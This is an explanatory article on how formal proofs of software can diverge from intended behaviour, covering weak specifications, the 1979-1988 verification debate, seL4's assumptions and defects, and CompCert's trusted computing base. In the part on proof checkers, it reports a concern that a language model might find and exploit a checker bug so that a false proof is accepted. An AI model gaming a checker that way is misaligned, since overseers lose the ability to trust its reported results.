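# Gaps between formal specifications and intended properties in verified software

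## What does a proof about a program establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what a written description requires. Testing checks the program's results on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody would have thought to try. Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and others laid the foundations in the 1960s, and for about twenty years the method worked only on small programs. Researchers have since verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels, the best known of which is seL4. AI systems have lately made such proofs much more common. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, in a single project.

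Systems with verified parts still have bugs, often with no mistake in the proof, because people rely on a different statement from the one they proved. The difference is easiest to see in a very small program.

### The parts of a verified program

The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! set at 1. A program for it fits on one line:

```
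fact n = if n = 0 then 1 else n * fact (n - 1)
```

A *specification* is the formal statement that a proof shows the program to satisfy. Here it might read: if n is a whole number and n ≥ 0, then fact n stops and returns n!. The "if" part is the *precondition*, which must hold when the program starts, and the "then" part is the *postcondition*, which must hold when it ends. If the precondition is false, the program may do anything. For example, given −1, fact calls itself on −2, −3 and so on without end, but the proof is still valid.

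The proof has two steps. For n = 0, the program returns 1, which is 0!. If fact (n − 1) returns (n − 1)!, then fact n returns n × (n − 1)!, which is n!. So the program is correct for 0, and therefore for 1, then 2, and so on.

This reasoning depends on a *machine model*, a mathematical description of the programming language, processor or operating system. In the model just used, whole numbers have no upper limit. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives almost exactly this program in Haskell and OCaml and computes the factorial of 30 in each. Haskell correctly returns 265252859812191058636308480000000, but OCaml returns 458793068007522304 because its ordinary integers are 63 bits wide on current machines and results that do not fit wrap around. The two-step proof therefore holds for the Haskell program, but for the OCaml program it holds only up to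 20, because 21! no longer fits. The OCaml specification would need the narrower precondition 0 ≤ n ≤ 20.

Larger programs need a proof in layers. A program is a *refinement* of a more abstract description if the description allows everything the program can do. For example, an abstract description of a phone book might be a table from names to numbers, while the real program keeps the entries in a tree to find them quickly. Once someone has proved that the tree program refines the table, anything true of every behaviour of the table is also true of every behaviour of the program, so later proofs can use the table and ignore the tree.

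Nobody reads these proofs in full. Instead, a *proof checker* goes through the steps and accepts the proof only if each one follows by a fixed rule. The proof does not cover the *trusted computing base*, which is everything else that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system. This includes the checker, the processor, and often the compiler that turns the program text into machine instructions. Keles concludes that definitions, machine models and provers need outside review, but proofs do not.

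### From the theorem to the deployed system

Nearly all such theorems have the same general form. Let B be the set of behaviours that the program can have in the machine model, and S the set of behaviours that the specification allows. Let A stand for the assumptions: the precondition, together with conditions on hardware, users and other software (*environment assumptions*). Then the theorem is:

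```
if A holds, then every behaviour in B is in S
```

The people who rely on the program, however, want every behaviour of the deployed system to have the *intended property*, whether or not anyone has written that property down.

Suppose the deployed system does something on a particular Tuesday. To conclude from the theorem that what it did was all right, one has to know that the assumptions held that day. One also has to know that the behaviour, described in the model's terms, is one of those in B. The theorem then places it in S, provided the theorem is true and the checker did not wave through a bad proof. And that helps only if everything in S is what people wanted. So the argument needs four further links:

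- The specification implies the intended property.
- The machine model matches the real machine.
- The assumptions hold in use.
- The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

The theorem supplies none of them, and each can fail while the others hold.

A program can satisfy its specification and still lack the intended property if the specification does not imply that property. Maurer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, compared verified programs to trade unionists who "work to rule", obeying every instruction to the letter to slow things down. He expected bugs such as a payment program mailing a check for $0.00 because nobody told it not to.

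Most proofs rely on a model in which a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, however, the attacker accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring row. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, point out that such an attack does not refute the proof, which remains true of the model. They also show that a model can be good enough for one property and useless for another. The manual for ARMv7 processors leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment. One formal model of these processors represents all such results by a single fixed constant, so somebody could use it to prove that an instruction returns the same unknown value every time, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot judged this discrepancy harmless for the properties that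 researchers had actually proved with the model, which concerned the isolation of one process from another. Finding the discrepancy required reading about 7,000 lines of definitions.

Assumptions fail when somebody uses the program in a way its authors excluded. Binary search looks up a name in an alphabetical list by checking the middle entry and discarding the half where the name cannot be. Its precondition is that the list is in order. If another part of the system hands over an unordered list, the search may miss a name that is there. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish assumptions that whoever deploys the system can enforce, such as a configuration setting, from assumptions about what an attacker can do and about the world, such as hardware working as documented. (The last kind overlaps with the machine model, and where one draws the line is partly a matter of convention.)

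A proof checker fails if a bug lets it accept a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. The usual defence is to keep the code that checks proofs small. According to Keles, people discussing new proofs in the language Lean now raise the possibility that a language model found and exploited such a bug, and a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate these proofs.

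The theorem is still useful. Testing also relies on an assumption, that the program in use will never reach a state the testers didn't visit, and this is almost certainly false for any program of interest. Murray and van Oorschot quote a summary that seems about right, that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". Reviewers can then check the four links instead of most of the code, which saves work as long as they do check them.

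### A sorting routine and its specification

Suppose a company wants a routine that takes a list a and returns a list b with the same items in ascending order. The person who writes the specification puts down only this:

```
for all positions i < j in b:  b[i] <= b[j]
```

A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output. The empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order, so the checker accepts the proof. This is a *weak specification*, meaning that programs its readers would reject can also satisfy it.

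The obvious repairs do not work. Require b to be as long as a, and a routine that returns a row of zeros will pass. Require in addition that every item of a occurs in b and every item of b occurs in a. Now [1, 1, 2] may still come back as [1, 2, 2]. What the specification needs is a count:

```
for every value x:  x occurs in b exactly as often as in a
```

In other words, b is a rearrangement of a. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input, because all copies of the smallest number must come first, then all copies of the next smallest, and so on.

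The empty-list mistake also occurs outside textbooks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a routine returning the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both inputs, and no element to appear twice. The empty list satisfies this specification for any input, because it used "only if" where "if and only if" was needed. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check found the error.

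Even with both conditions in place, a good deal remains unsaid about sorting. To begin with, does the routine stop? Some proof methods establish only that if a program stops, its answer is right, and on that reading an endless loop satisfies every specification. Maurer gives a pretty example of how to rule this out. His program sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbours. If the pair at position I is in order, the program moves one position forward. If not, it swaps the two and moves one position back. The position wanders up and down, so it is not obvious that the program ever finishes. Maurer's solution was to watch the number

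```
2U - I + 99
```

where U counts all pairs in the list, adjacent or not, that are out of order. A step forward lowers this number by 1. A swap lowers U by 1 and, with the step back, lowers I by 1 as well, so the total falls by 2 and rises by 1. (A swap at the very start of the list, where the program cannot step back, lowers the total by 3.) The number never goes below zero inside the loop, so the loop must end.

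The same argument also limits the running time. U is at most 4,950 for 100 numbers, so the program repeats its loop at most 9,999 times. But the specification contains no such limit. A routine that tries every ordering of the list until it finds the right one also satisfies both conditions. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and at a billion a second the worst case takes 77 years. The specification doesn't limit memory either, so the routine could store all those orderings first, or leave copies of the list in memory after it finishes.

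The specification also leaves open the order of equal items. Suppose the list holds people and their scores, already in alphabetical order: Ana 2, Ben 1, Cy 2. Sorting by score may return Ben, Ana, Cy or Ben, Cy, Ana. Both meet the specification, though most users would want Ana and Cy kept in alphabetical order. To ensure this, one can add the condition that if two items have equal scores, the one that comes first in the input a also comes first in the output b. "Ascending" can be ambiguous too, since many systems put 10 before 9 if the numbers are stored as text.

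Some of these omissions are easier to fix than others. Specifying the order of equal items takes one more line. Specifying running time requires a machine model that counts steps. Many models have no notion of time, so a specification written in their terms cannot describe running time or the leaking of secrets through timing, which is one kind of *side channel*.

### The dispute of 1979 to 1988

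Computer scientists argued about most of this long before there were large verified programs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) began the criticism in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it. Nobody would ever do that with a 20,000-line verification of an input/output package, they said, so it could not earn anyone's confidence. They also argued that getting from what people want, which is informal, to a program, which is formal, must involve an informal step. Finally, they argued that agreement between a program and its specification is significant only if the two are independent, but that in practice people adjust each to fit the other.

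The letters that followed were mixed. Lamport replied that a program with no demonstration of its correctness is only a conjecture. Maurer conceded the informal step, writing that we can prove whether a program meets its specification but not whether the specification is what users wanted. He thought that in practice more of the bugs were in the specification. Richard Hill, a practitioner, agreed, and cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations that spent 40 percent of their maintenance and enhancement hours on enhancements for users and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. This is loose evidence, since users also ask for new features when the original specification was fine. Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, objected that a formal specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier merely compares two encodings of the same wish. His objection is strong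 when the specification is as long as the code, but much weaker for sorting, where two lines can specify a long and intricate routine.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, moved the argument from specifications to models. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith wrote that even if someone had verified the system, there is no reason to think the proof would have covered the moon, because it was not in the designers' model of the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models but no such theory of how models relate to the world. He proposed that computer scientists give up the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions.

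Fetzer (1988) went furthest, in *Program Verification*. He argued that algorithms are logical structures and can be proved correct, but programs are causal models of those structures that run on physical machines, so a completely reliable guarantee of their performance is impossible even in theory. The reaction was furious, and Barwise (1989) reported the better replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Young and another Smith answered that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the gap is small, and anyone who thinks it fatal must give up physics as well. Barwise himself held that verification is applied mathematics and has the same limits as the rest of it. He thought the computer was easy to model compared with its surroundings, above all its users. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and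 the problem of Fetzer*, finds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "proof".

The comparison with applied mathematics is mostly fair, but it is weaker for programs because they are not continuous. Barwise noted that conclusions from roughly true axioms will be roughly true if the world is continuous enough. For example, if an engineer's figure for the strength of steel is off by one percent, the bridge will be slightly weaker than planned. But De Millo and colleagues had stressed that altering a single bit can wreck a program, and Paulson, from the other side of the dispute, likens a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. If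 a verifier's model is wrong in one detail, the system may fail completely, and the size of the error can't be used to predict this.

De Millo and his colleagues predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for real programs, but it now appears routinely. Proofs did not need human readers, because machines could check them. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity and argued that formal verification is compatible with this. The specification and the model still need human readers. Keles thinks that well-known systems used to get this scrutiny without anyone planning it. Researchers staked their reputations on the theorem being worth proving, reviewers examined it, and other people built on the result. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps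 a thousandfold, far beyond what that kind of scrutiny can cover. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead say which properties of which system have been verified.

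## What do the seL4 proofs cover, and what do they leave out?

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it does very little: it shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls access. Device drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token that gives a particular right to a particular object. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the kernel runs in autonomous aircraft, national security systems and mass-produced electric cars.

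### From the abstract specification to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) announced the first proof in an earlier paper also titled *seL4*. It covered the kernel's 8,700 lines of C but not its 600 lines of assembler, in which programmers write individual machine instructions. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to link three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, illustrates how these descriptions differ.

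The *abstract specification* is about 4,900 lines long. A *thread* is one running sequence of a program's instructions, and for the scheduler the specification amounts to this:

```
pick any thread that is ready to run, and switch to it
OR switch to the idle thread, which does nothing
```

The *executable specification* has 13,000 lines, which a tool translated from a prototype in the language Haskell. It settles the choice. The kernel searches its queues from the highest priority down, takes the first thread that is ready, and runs the idle thread only if there is none. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays, for speed. Call the three descriptions A, E and C. The team proved the first two of these lines, and the third follows:

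```
E refines A
C refines E
C refines A
```

To prove that C refines E, one first defines when a state of the C program matches a state of the specification. One then shows that whenever s matches σ and the C program can go from s to s′, the specification can go from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If this is true of every possible step, two states that match at the start will be followed by states that match. Most of the labour went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, facts that every kernel call must preserve, for example that a pointer meant for a thread always leads to a thread. In the model, user programs may do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. It implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns, as long as the assumptions hold.

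On its own, the abstract specification would allow a scheduler that always chose the idle thread, so no program would ever run. The executable specification rules this out, but it is longer, and anyone who wants to know how the scheduler handles priorities has to read it.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. For instance, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for NULL. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security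 hole.

The proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one had already exposed the deeper faults. It led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user-supplied input, and the rest made the proof easier. De Millo and his colleagues had warned that people would adjust program and specification to fit each other. That happened here, though the adjustments also removed real bugs. Klein and colleagues grant the cynic's point that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts.

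The 2009 theorem stopped at the C code, so users still had to trust the compiler, GCC, which is many times larger than the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, later built a tool that proves that the machine code GCC produced for the kernel behaves as the C proof assumes. This shows that GCC made no relevant mistake when compiling that code, not that GCC is correct in general. The group's page *The seL4 verification project* lists this proof for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors. The proof relies partly on automatic solvers, which give somewhat less assurance than Isabelle.

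### What the security theorems require

A proof of functional correctness does not show whether the specified behaviour is secure. Heiser explains that the seL4 team therefore proved specific security properties of the specification, and that these properties also hold for the C code.

The *integrity* theorem states that the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation. The system's builder decides what is authorised. If the builder gives two components write access to the same memory, each can corrupt the other's data there without contradicting the theorem. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* therefore makes it a condition that components needing isolation have no write access to each other. For some configurations, a verified program reads a formal description of access rights and sets up the system to match at boot. A related availability theorem states that one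 program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

The *confidentiality* theorem is about information flow. Suppose programs in a group H hold secrets, and the builder has authorised no flow from H to another group L. Write s ~ t if the states s and t look the same to L. The property, called *noninterference*, is then:

```
if s ~ t at the start, then s' ~ t' after any number of steps
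```

L sees the same thing in any two runs that differ only in what belongs to H. This guarantee needs a stricter set-up than integrity does. The groups must be *domains*, to which the scheduler gives separate slices of time, and the theorem does not hold between arbitrary threads. The timetable also must not depend on what the programs do, or L could learn about H from the timing of its own turns. Until 2026, developers had to build a single timetable into the kernel for the whole life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, calls this hard to apply in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026), dated March 31, added a way to load timetables while the system runs, and Proofcraft verified it. A system can now use long slices while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

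Noninterference covers only the channels that exist in the model, and timing is not one of them.

### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the theorems take for granted.

The seL4 proofs don't cover the assembly code that handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware, which is about 340 lines on Arm and a similar amount on other processors. When the kernel switches threads, this code has to save the first thread's registers and restore the second's. If it misses a register, one program may see or overwrite a value that belongs to another. The kernel's developers check this code by manual review.

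The boot code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into its starting state. The proof shows that every call preserves the invariants, so it guarantees them only if they hold in that starting state. If the boot code listed the kernel's own memory as free, for example, the kernel might later give that memory to a user program. The developers rely on review here too, although they once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct at the level of its executable design. Anyone who moves seL4 to a new board also has to describe that board's memory correctly.

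A less obvious assumption of the proof is that low-level code manages caches and address translation correctly. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using *page tables* that the kernel maintains. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in a small buffer, the TLB. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from program X and gives it to program Y. Unless something clears the old entry from the TLB, X can keep writing to memory that now belongs to Y, even though the page tables forbid it. Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing to check that the low-level code clears the right entries at the right time.

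Address translation also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved a list of conditions under which this is harmless but did not machine-check that the list is complete, and the Foundation writes that "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

The proofs assume that the chip behaves as the formal model predicts, provided it is run within its operating conditions and not tampered with. If a cosmic ray or a row-hammer attack flips a bit in a page table, a program may gain access to memory it should not be able to reach. Whoever chooses and houses the hardware is responsible for checking this assumption, but in practice they mostly rely on the manufacturer. Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, but Heiser notes that nothing guarantees that a given chip implements them correctly.

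The proofs also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked them correctly. The seL4 Foundation tells readers to worry about the other assumptions first, and the defects recorded since then support this advice.

### A device that writes to memory by itself

The remaining assumption concerns *direct memory access* (DMA). Many devices copy data to and from memory themselves, because it would waste the processor's time to move every byte. In December 2015 Corey Richardson raised the example of a disk controller on the seL4 mailing list. It works like this:

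1. The disk driver, an ordinary program outside the kernel, writes a physical memory address into a table that the controller reads.
2. The driver tells the controller to fetch a block from the disk.
3. The controller copies the block to that address.

The third step bypasses the processor's address translation, and the kernel isn't running at the time. If the address is where the kernel keeps its page tables, the block from the disk overwrites them. A malicious driver could choose a block whose contents give it access to all of memory. The theorem does not cover such a write, because in the model only the processor and its address-translation unit access memory directly.

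Gerwin Klein replied that seL4 does not enforce the absence of DMA and in general cannot, so users must check this assumption for their own systems. They can leave out devices that use DMA, deny every program access to them, verify their drivers, or trust the drivers unverified. They can also use hardware with an IOMMU, a second translation unit between devices and memory that blocks access to addresses the kernel has not allowed. Klein wrote that users are "fine" with an IOMMU because seL4 is then "in control".

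That is good engineering advice, but the proofs don't cover it. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes the IOMMU into account. A builder who uses one therefore trusts unproved kernel code instead of unproved drivers. This is usually an improvement, because one piece of code then guards against all of the drivers.

### Which configurations have which proofs

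Developers build seL4 for a particular processor and set of options, and each proof covers only certain builds. Andronick, who runs Proofcraft, warned in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel. The table combines the Foundation's list, Proofcraft's 2026 announcements and Trustworthy Systems' record of machine-code proofs. "Real-time" refers to the MCS option, which strictly limits how much processor time each task can use.

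| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm 32-bit with floating point | yes | no | no |
| Arm 32-bit with virtual machines | yes | no | no |
| Arm 64-bit | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit, real-time | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |
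| Arm 64-bit, real-time | in progress | no | no |
| x86 64-bit | yes, except an optimised message route | no | no |
| Several cores | in progress | no | no |

Coverage has grown quickly. In 2024, 18 of 32 configurations had proofs, according to a seL4 Foundation presentation. By November 2025, every supported Arm board had a verified configuration, including recent Raspberry Pi models. Among the RISC-V boards in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms*, only the HiFive Unleashed has a verified configuration, and 32-bit x86 has none.

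The seL4 proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, but most modern boards have several. *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) qualifies the slogan "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel" with the footnote "only when running on a single core". The proofs assume that only one kernel call uses the kernel's memory at a time. With two cores, one call could change a queue while another is reading it. The multicore version uses a lock to prevent this, but no proof covers the lock. In July 2026 the developers fixed a fault on x86 that could make a thread resume at the wrong instruction after trying to acquire the lock. Proofcraft is now extending the proofs to a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

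Strictly, the seL4 theorems imply nothing about configurations other than the verified ones. Even if only five percent of the code differs, the proof may not hold for the other 95 percent, because the invariants concern the whole kernel and new code anywhere can break them. Klein and colleagues once added a feature, single-use capabilities for replying to messages, that changed less than five percent of the code. It falsified several invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. An unverified build is still a small, carefully designed kernel closely related to one with a proof, which is decent evidence of its correctness but not a guarantee. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), whose system runs on such a build, lists the unverified start-up code, device drivers and platform code among its assumptions.

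### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of deployment. Such a defect would contradict the theorem, so its absence is good evidence that Isabelle and the model of C are sound, but not that the specification is right. The Foundation also says it found small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations.

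The more serious ones appear in the seL4 Foundation's release notes *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fixed | Defect | Configurations affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2024 | Sending an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor crashed the kernel | Unverified: Arm with several cores and virtual machines |
| July 1, 2024 | Cleared memory could still show its old contents to reads that bypass the cache | Some Arm platforms |
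| November 25, 2025 | Creating several virtual processors from one block of memory crashed the kernel | Unverified: x86 with virtual machines |
| July 22, 2026 | A virtual machine and its monitor, working together, could run their own code in kernel mode | Unverified: 64-bit x86 with 64-bit virtual machines |
| July 22, 2026 | A cache operation on a page no longer in use crashed the kernel | 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations |
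| July 22, 2026 | One virtual machine could overwrite a register value belonging to another | Arm with virtual machines, including verified configurations |

In the last two, assumptions failed in kernels that had proofs. In the crash, a program maps a page of memory, then unmaps the page table that the page depends on, but still holds a capability that looks valid. When the program asks the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel uses an unmapped address and the whole system stops. The bug was in every earlier version. The theorem is that the kernel never crashes if the assumptions hold, and one of them is that cache operations work. Systems built with the two standard frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components the capabilities that this attack needs.

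Defects in the specification are harder to identify. One possible example is a fault, fixed in November 2025, that let the kernel undo changes to a virtual machine's timer settings. Ryan Barry found it while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. The functional-correctness proof for that architecture was already complete, so either the specification contained the same mistake or the proof did not model the registers that hold these settings in enough detail to reveal the fault.

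The proofs also leave out the reference manual, which describes each seL4 call in English for programmers. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has proved that the abstract specification satisfies these descriptions. For example, a program calls Recv to wait for a signal. If there is no signal, the kernel puts the program to sleep, handles any number of unrelated calls and interrupts, and wakes the program when another one sends the signal. The manual describes this as a single operation, but the existing proofs treat each entry into the kernel separately. Researchers who verified part of Microkit had to assume that seL4's calls behave as they expected. Sison and colleagues have almost finished the missing proofs for a few cases, including Recv.

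The developers defend the assumptions as explicit, small and, in theory, removable. Making them explicit has clearly helped. The July 2026 release focused on validating assumptions, and for the next one, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code in verified configurations that is outside the proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed in that code. The unproved parts are small but still need checking. The cache bug survived years of manual review, whereas the Foundation knows of no such defect in the kernel's 10,000 verified lines.

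The seL4 proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct on two kinds of processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) suggests that other assumptions could also be removed. Its proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, models several processors, page-table lookups, interrupts and DMA instead of relying on assumptions about them. The seL4 Foundation says that combining all such results for seL4 is still a significant scientific challenge, and that people will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by means other than proof.

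## Where were bugs found in CompCert and in verified distributed systems?

A mistake in a compiler can put a bug into a correct program. To address this, the seL4 researchers checked GCC's output for one kernel. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues verified a compiler, CompCert, instead, so their proof covers every program compiled with it. CompCert accepts almost all of C. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) puts CompCert at 135,000 lines and six person-years of work. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for critical avionics software on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

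### What CompCert's theorem covers

The CompCert manual gives the theorem in roughly this form:

```
if the compiler turns source program S into code C without reporting an error,
then the observable behaviour of C improves on one that S allows
```

Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its accesses to "volatile" variables (often device registers), and whether and how it stops. It excludes running time and memory use, so code that takes equally long for every secret key may no longer do so after compilation. The theorem refers to "one" behaviour that S allows because C sometimes leaves a choice open, such as the order in which to compute a function's arguments. It also allows the compiler to fail, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, and only use and testing show that CompCert does compile programs.

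The word "improves" contains the main condition. C has many kinds of *undefined behaviour*, operations to which the language standard gives no meaning at all. If the source program performs one, the compiled program may do anything. For example:

```
int digits[4];
int unlocked = 0;

void store(int i, int d) { digits[i] = d; }
```

The array has elements 0 to 3, so `store(4, 1)` writes past its end. If `unlocked` happens to come straight after the array in memory, the call sets it to 1 and opens the lock. Attackers rely on such writes. CompCert's theorem still holds, because the source program had no defined behaviour to preserve. Somebody has to prove separately that `i` is always between 0 and 3, and the theorem then extends that result to the compiled code.

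Other compilers can remove safety checks when a program has undefined behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) mentions a case from Google's Native Client, which confined untrusted programs. After a routine code cleanup, the program computed `1<<32` on a machine with 32-bit integers, which is undefined. The compiler then turned one of the confinement checks into an instruction that did nothing, as the C standard permits.

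### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing 11 C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. Their generator, Csmith, produces programs that print a checksum of their global variables. The programs avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and do not depend on choices the standard leaves to compilers, so every correct compiler must give the same checksum. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

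"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For instance, the GCC that came with one version of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of two small variables, so that 1 was treated as greater than 255.

In CompCert they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the program text and works out the types. One of them affected this function:

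```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so it is greater than −1 and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0, apparently because the front end had marked the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. The proof covers only the stages after the front end, so the verified part correctly translated a program that was already wrong. Leroy later moved this kind of implicit conversion into the verified part.

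Most compilers also had many bugs in the middle end, the stage that optimises the program. Csmith found none there in CompCert in about six CPU-years of testing. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no bugs that produced incorrect code.

This is strong evidence, but it does not cover floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, which Csmith did not then generate. Testing alone can also be very effective. In a run of a million random programs, LLVM 1.9 miscompiled about 0.2 percent, while LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only 0.0002 percent. By then, LLVM's developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith itself had found, so Csmith was no longer an independent test of their work, whereas CompCert's optimiser had passed without such fixes.

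### A number too large for its instruction

The researchers also found a fault in CompCert's machine model for PowerPC processors. When a C function starts, it needs a *stack frame*, a piece of memory for its local variables. Register r1 holds the address of the current frame, and each new frame goes directly below the previous one.

CompCert's verified part does not write the real instructions for this. It outputs an abstract instruction, Pallocframe, which in the model creates a fresh block of memory, saves the old r1 in it and points r1 to the block. The model puts no limit on the size of the block. Unverified code then prints a real instruction in its place, and for one large frame it printed this:

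```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

This instruction would store r1 at an address 44,432 bytes lower and then make that address the new r1. But the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. If a tool had kept only the lowest 16 bits, −44,432 would have become 21,104, and r1 would have moved up into memory belonging to the calling functions instead of down into free memory.

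The assembler, the separate program that turns printed instructions into bits, rejected the number, so the user got an error message instead of a wrong program. According to a comment in *Library Asm*, CompCert's PowerPC model from that period, the developers left the 16-bit limits out of the model and relied on the assembler to report violations. The comment also says that CompCert's code generator stays within the limits, but it did not for large frames.

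The proof was valid, and the omission was deliberate and documented, but the safety of the result depended on a program outside the proof. The same comment is still in CompCert's current model, *Module Asm*, and similar faults have recurred. *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017), release notes from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, lists an overflow in ARM addresses caused by large stack frames.

### What users of CompCert still trust

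Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code in spite of its proof. Users have to trust:

- the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), its translation of the verified compiler into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler
- the preprocessor and most of the front end
- the formal descriptions of C and of each processor's instructions
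- the code that expands abstract instructions into real ones and prints them
- the external assembler and linker, which produce the final program
- the conventions for calling code that other compilers produced, and the C library.

CompCert's memory model assumes infinite memory, so a request for more memory always succeeds in the model. In principle, a verified optimisation could therefore delete a program's own check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. The formal description of C is also a problem when combining proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser's reason for not simply compiling seL4 with CompCert, which is that nobody can be certain the two projects' formal descriptions of C agree.

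According to the manual, the developers have proved about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms. The defects in the table come from Monniaux and Boulmé and from AbsInt's release notes, *CompCert 3.5* (2019).

| Part | Defect | Effect on compiled programs |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Took the size of an outer array instead of an inner one with the same name | An array got 3 bytes instead of 4 |
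| Instruction printer | Wrong order of operands in some instructions that compute a × b + c | Wrong results |
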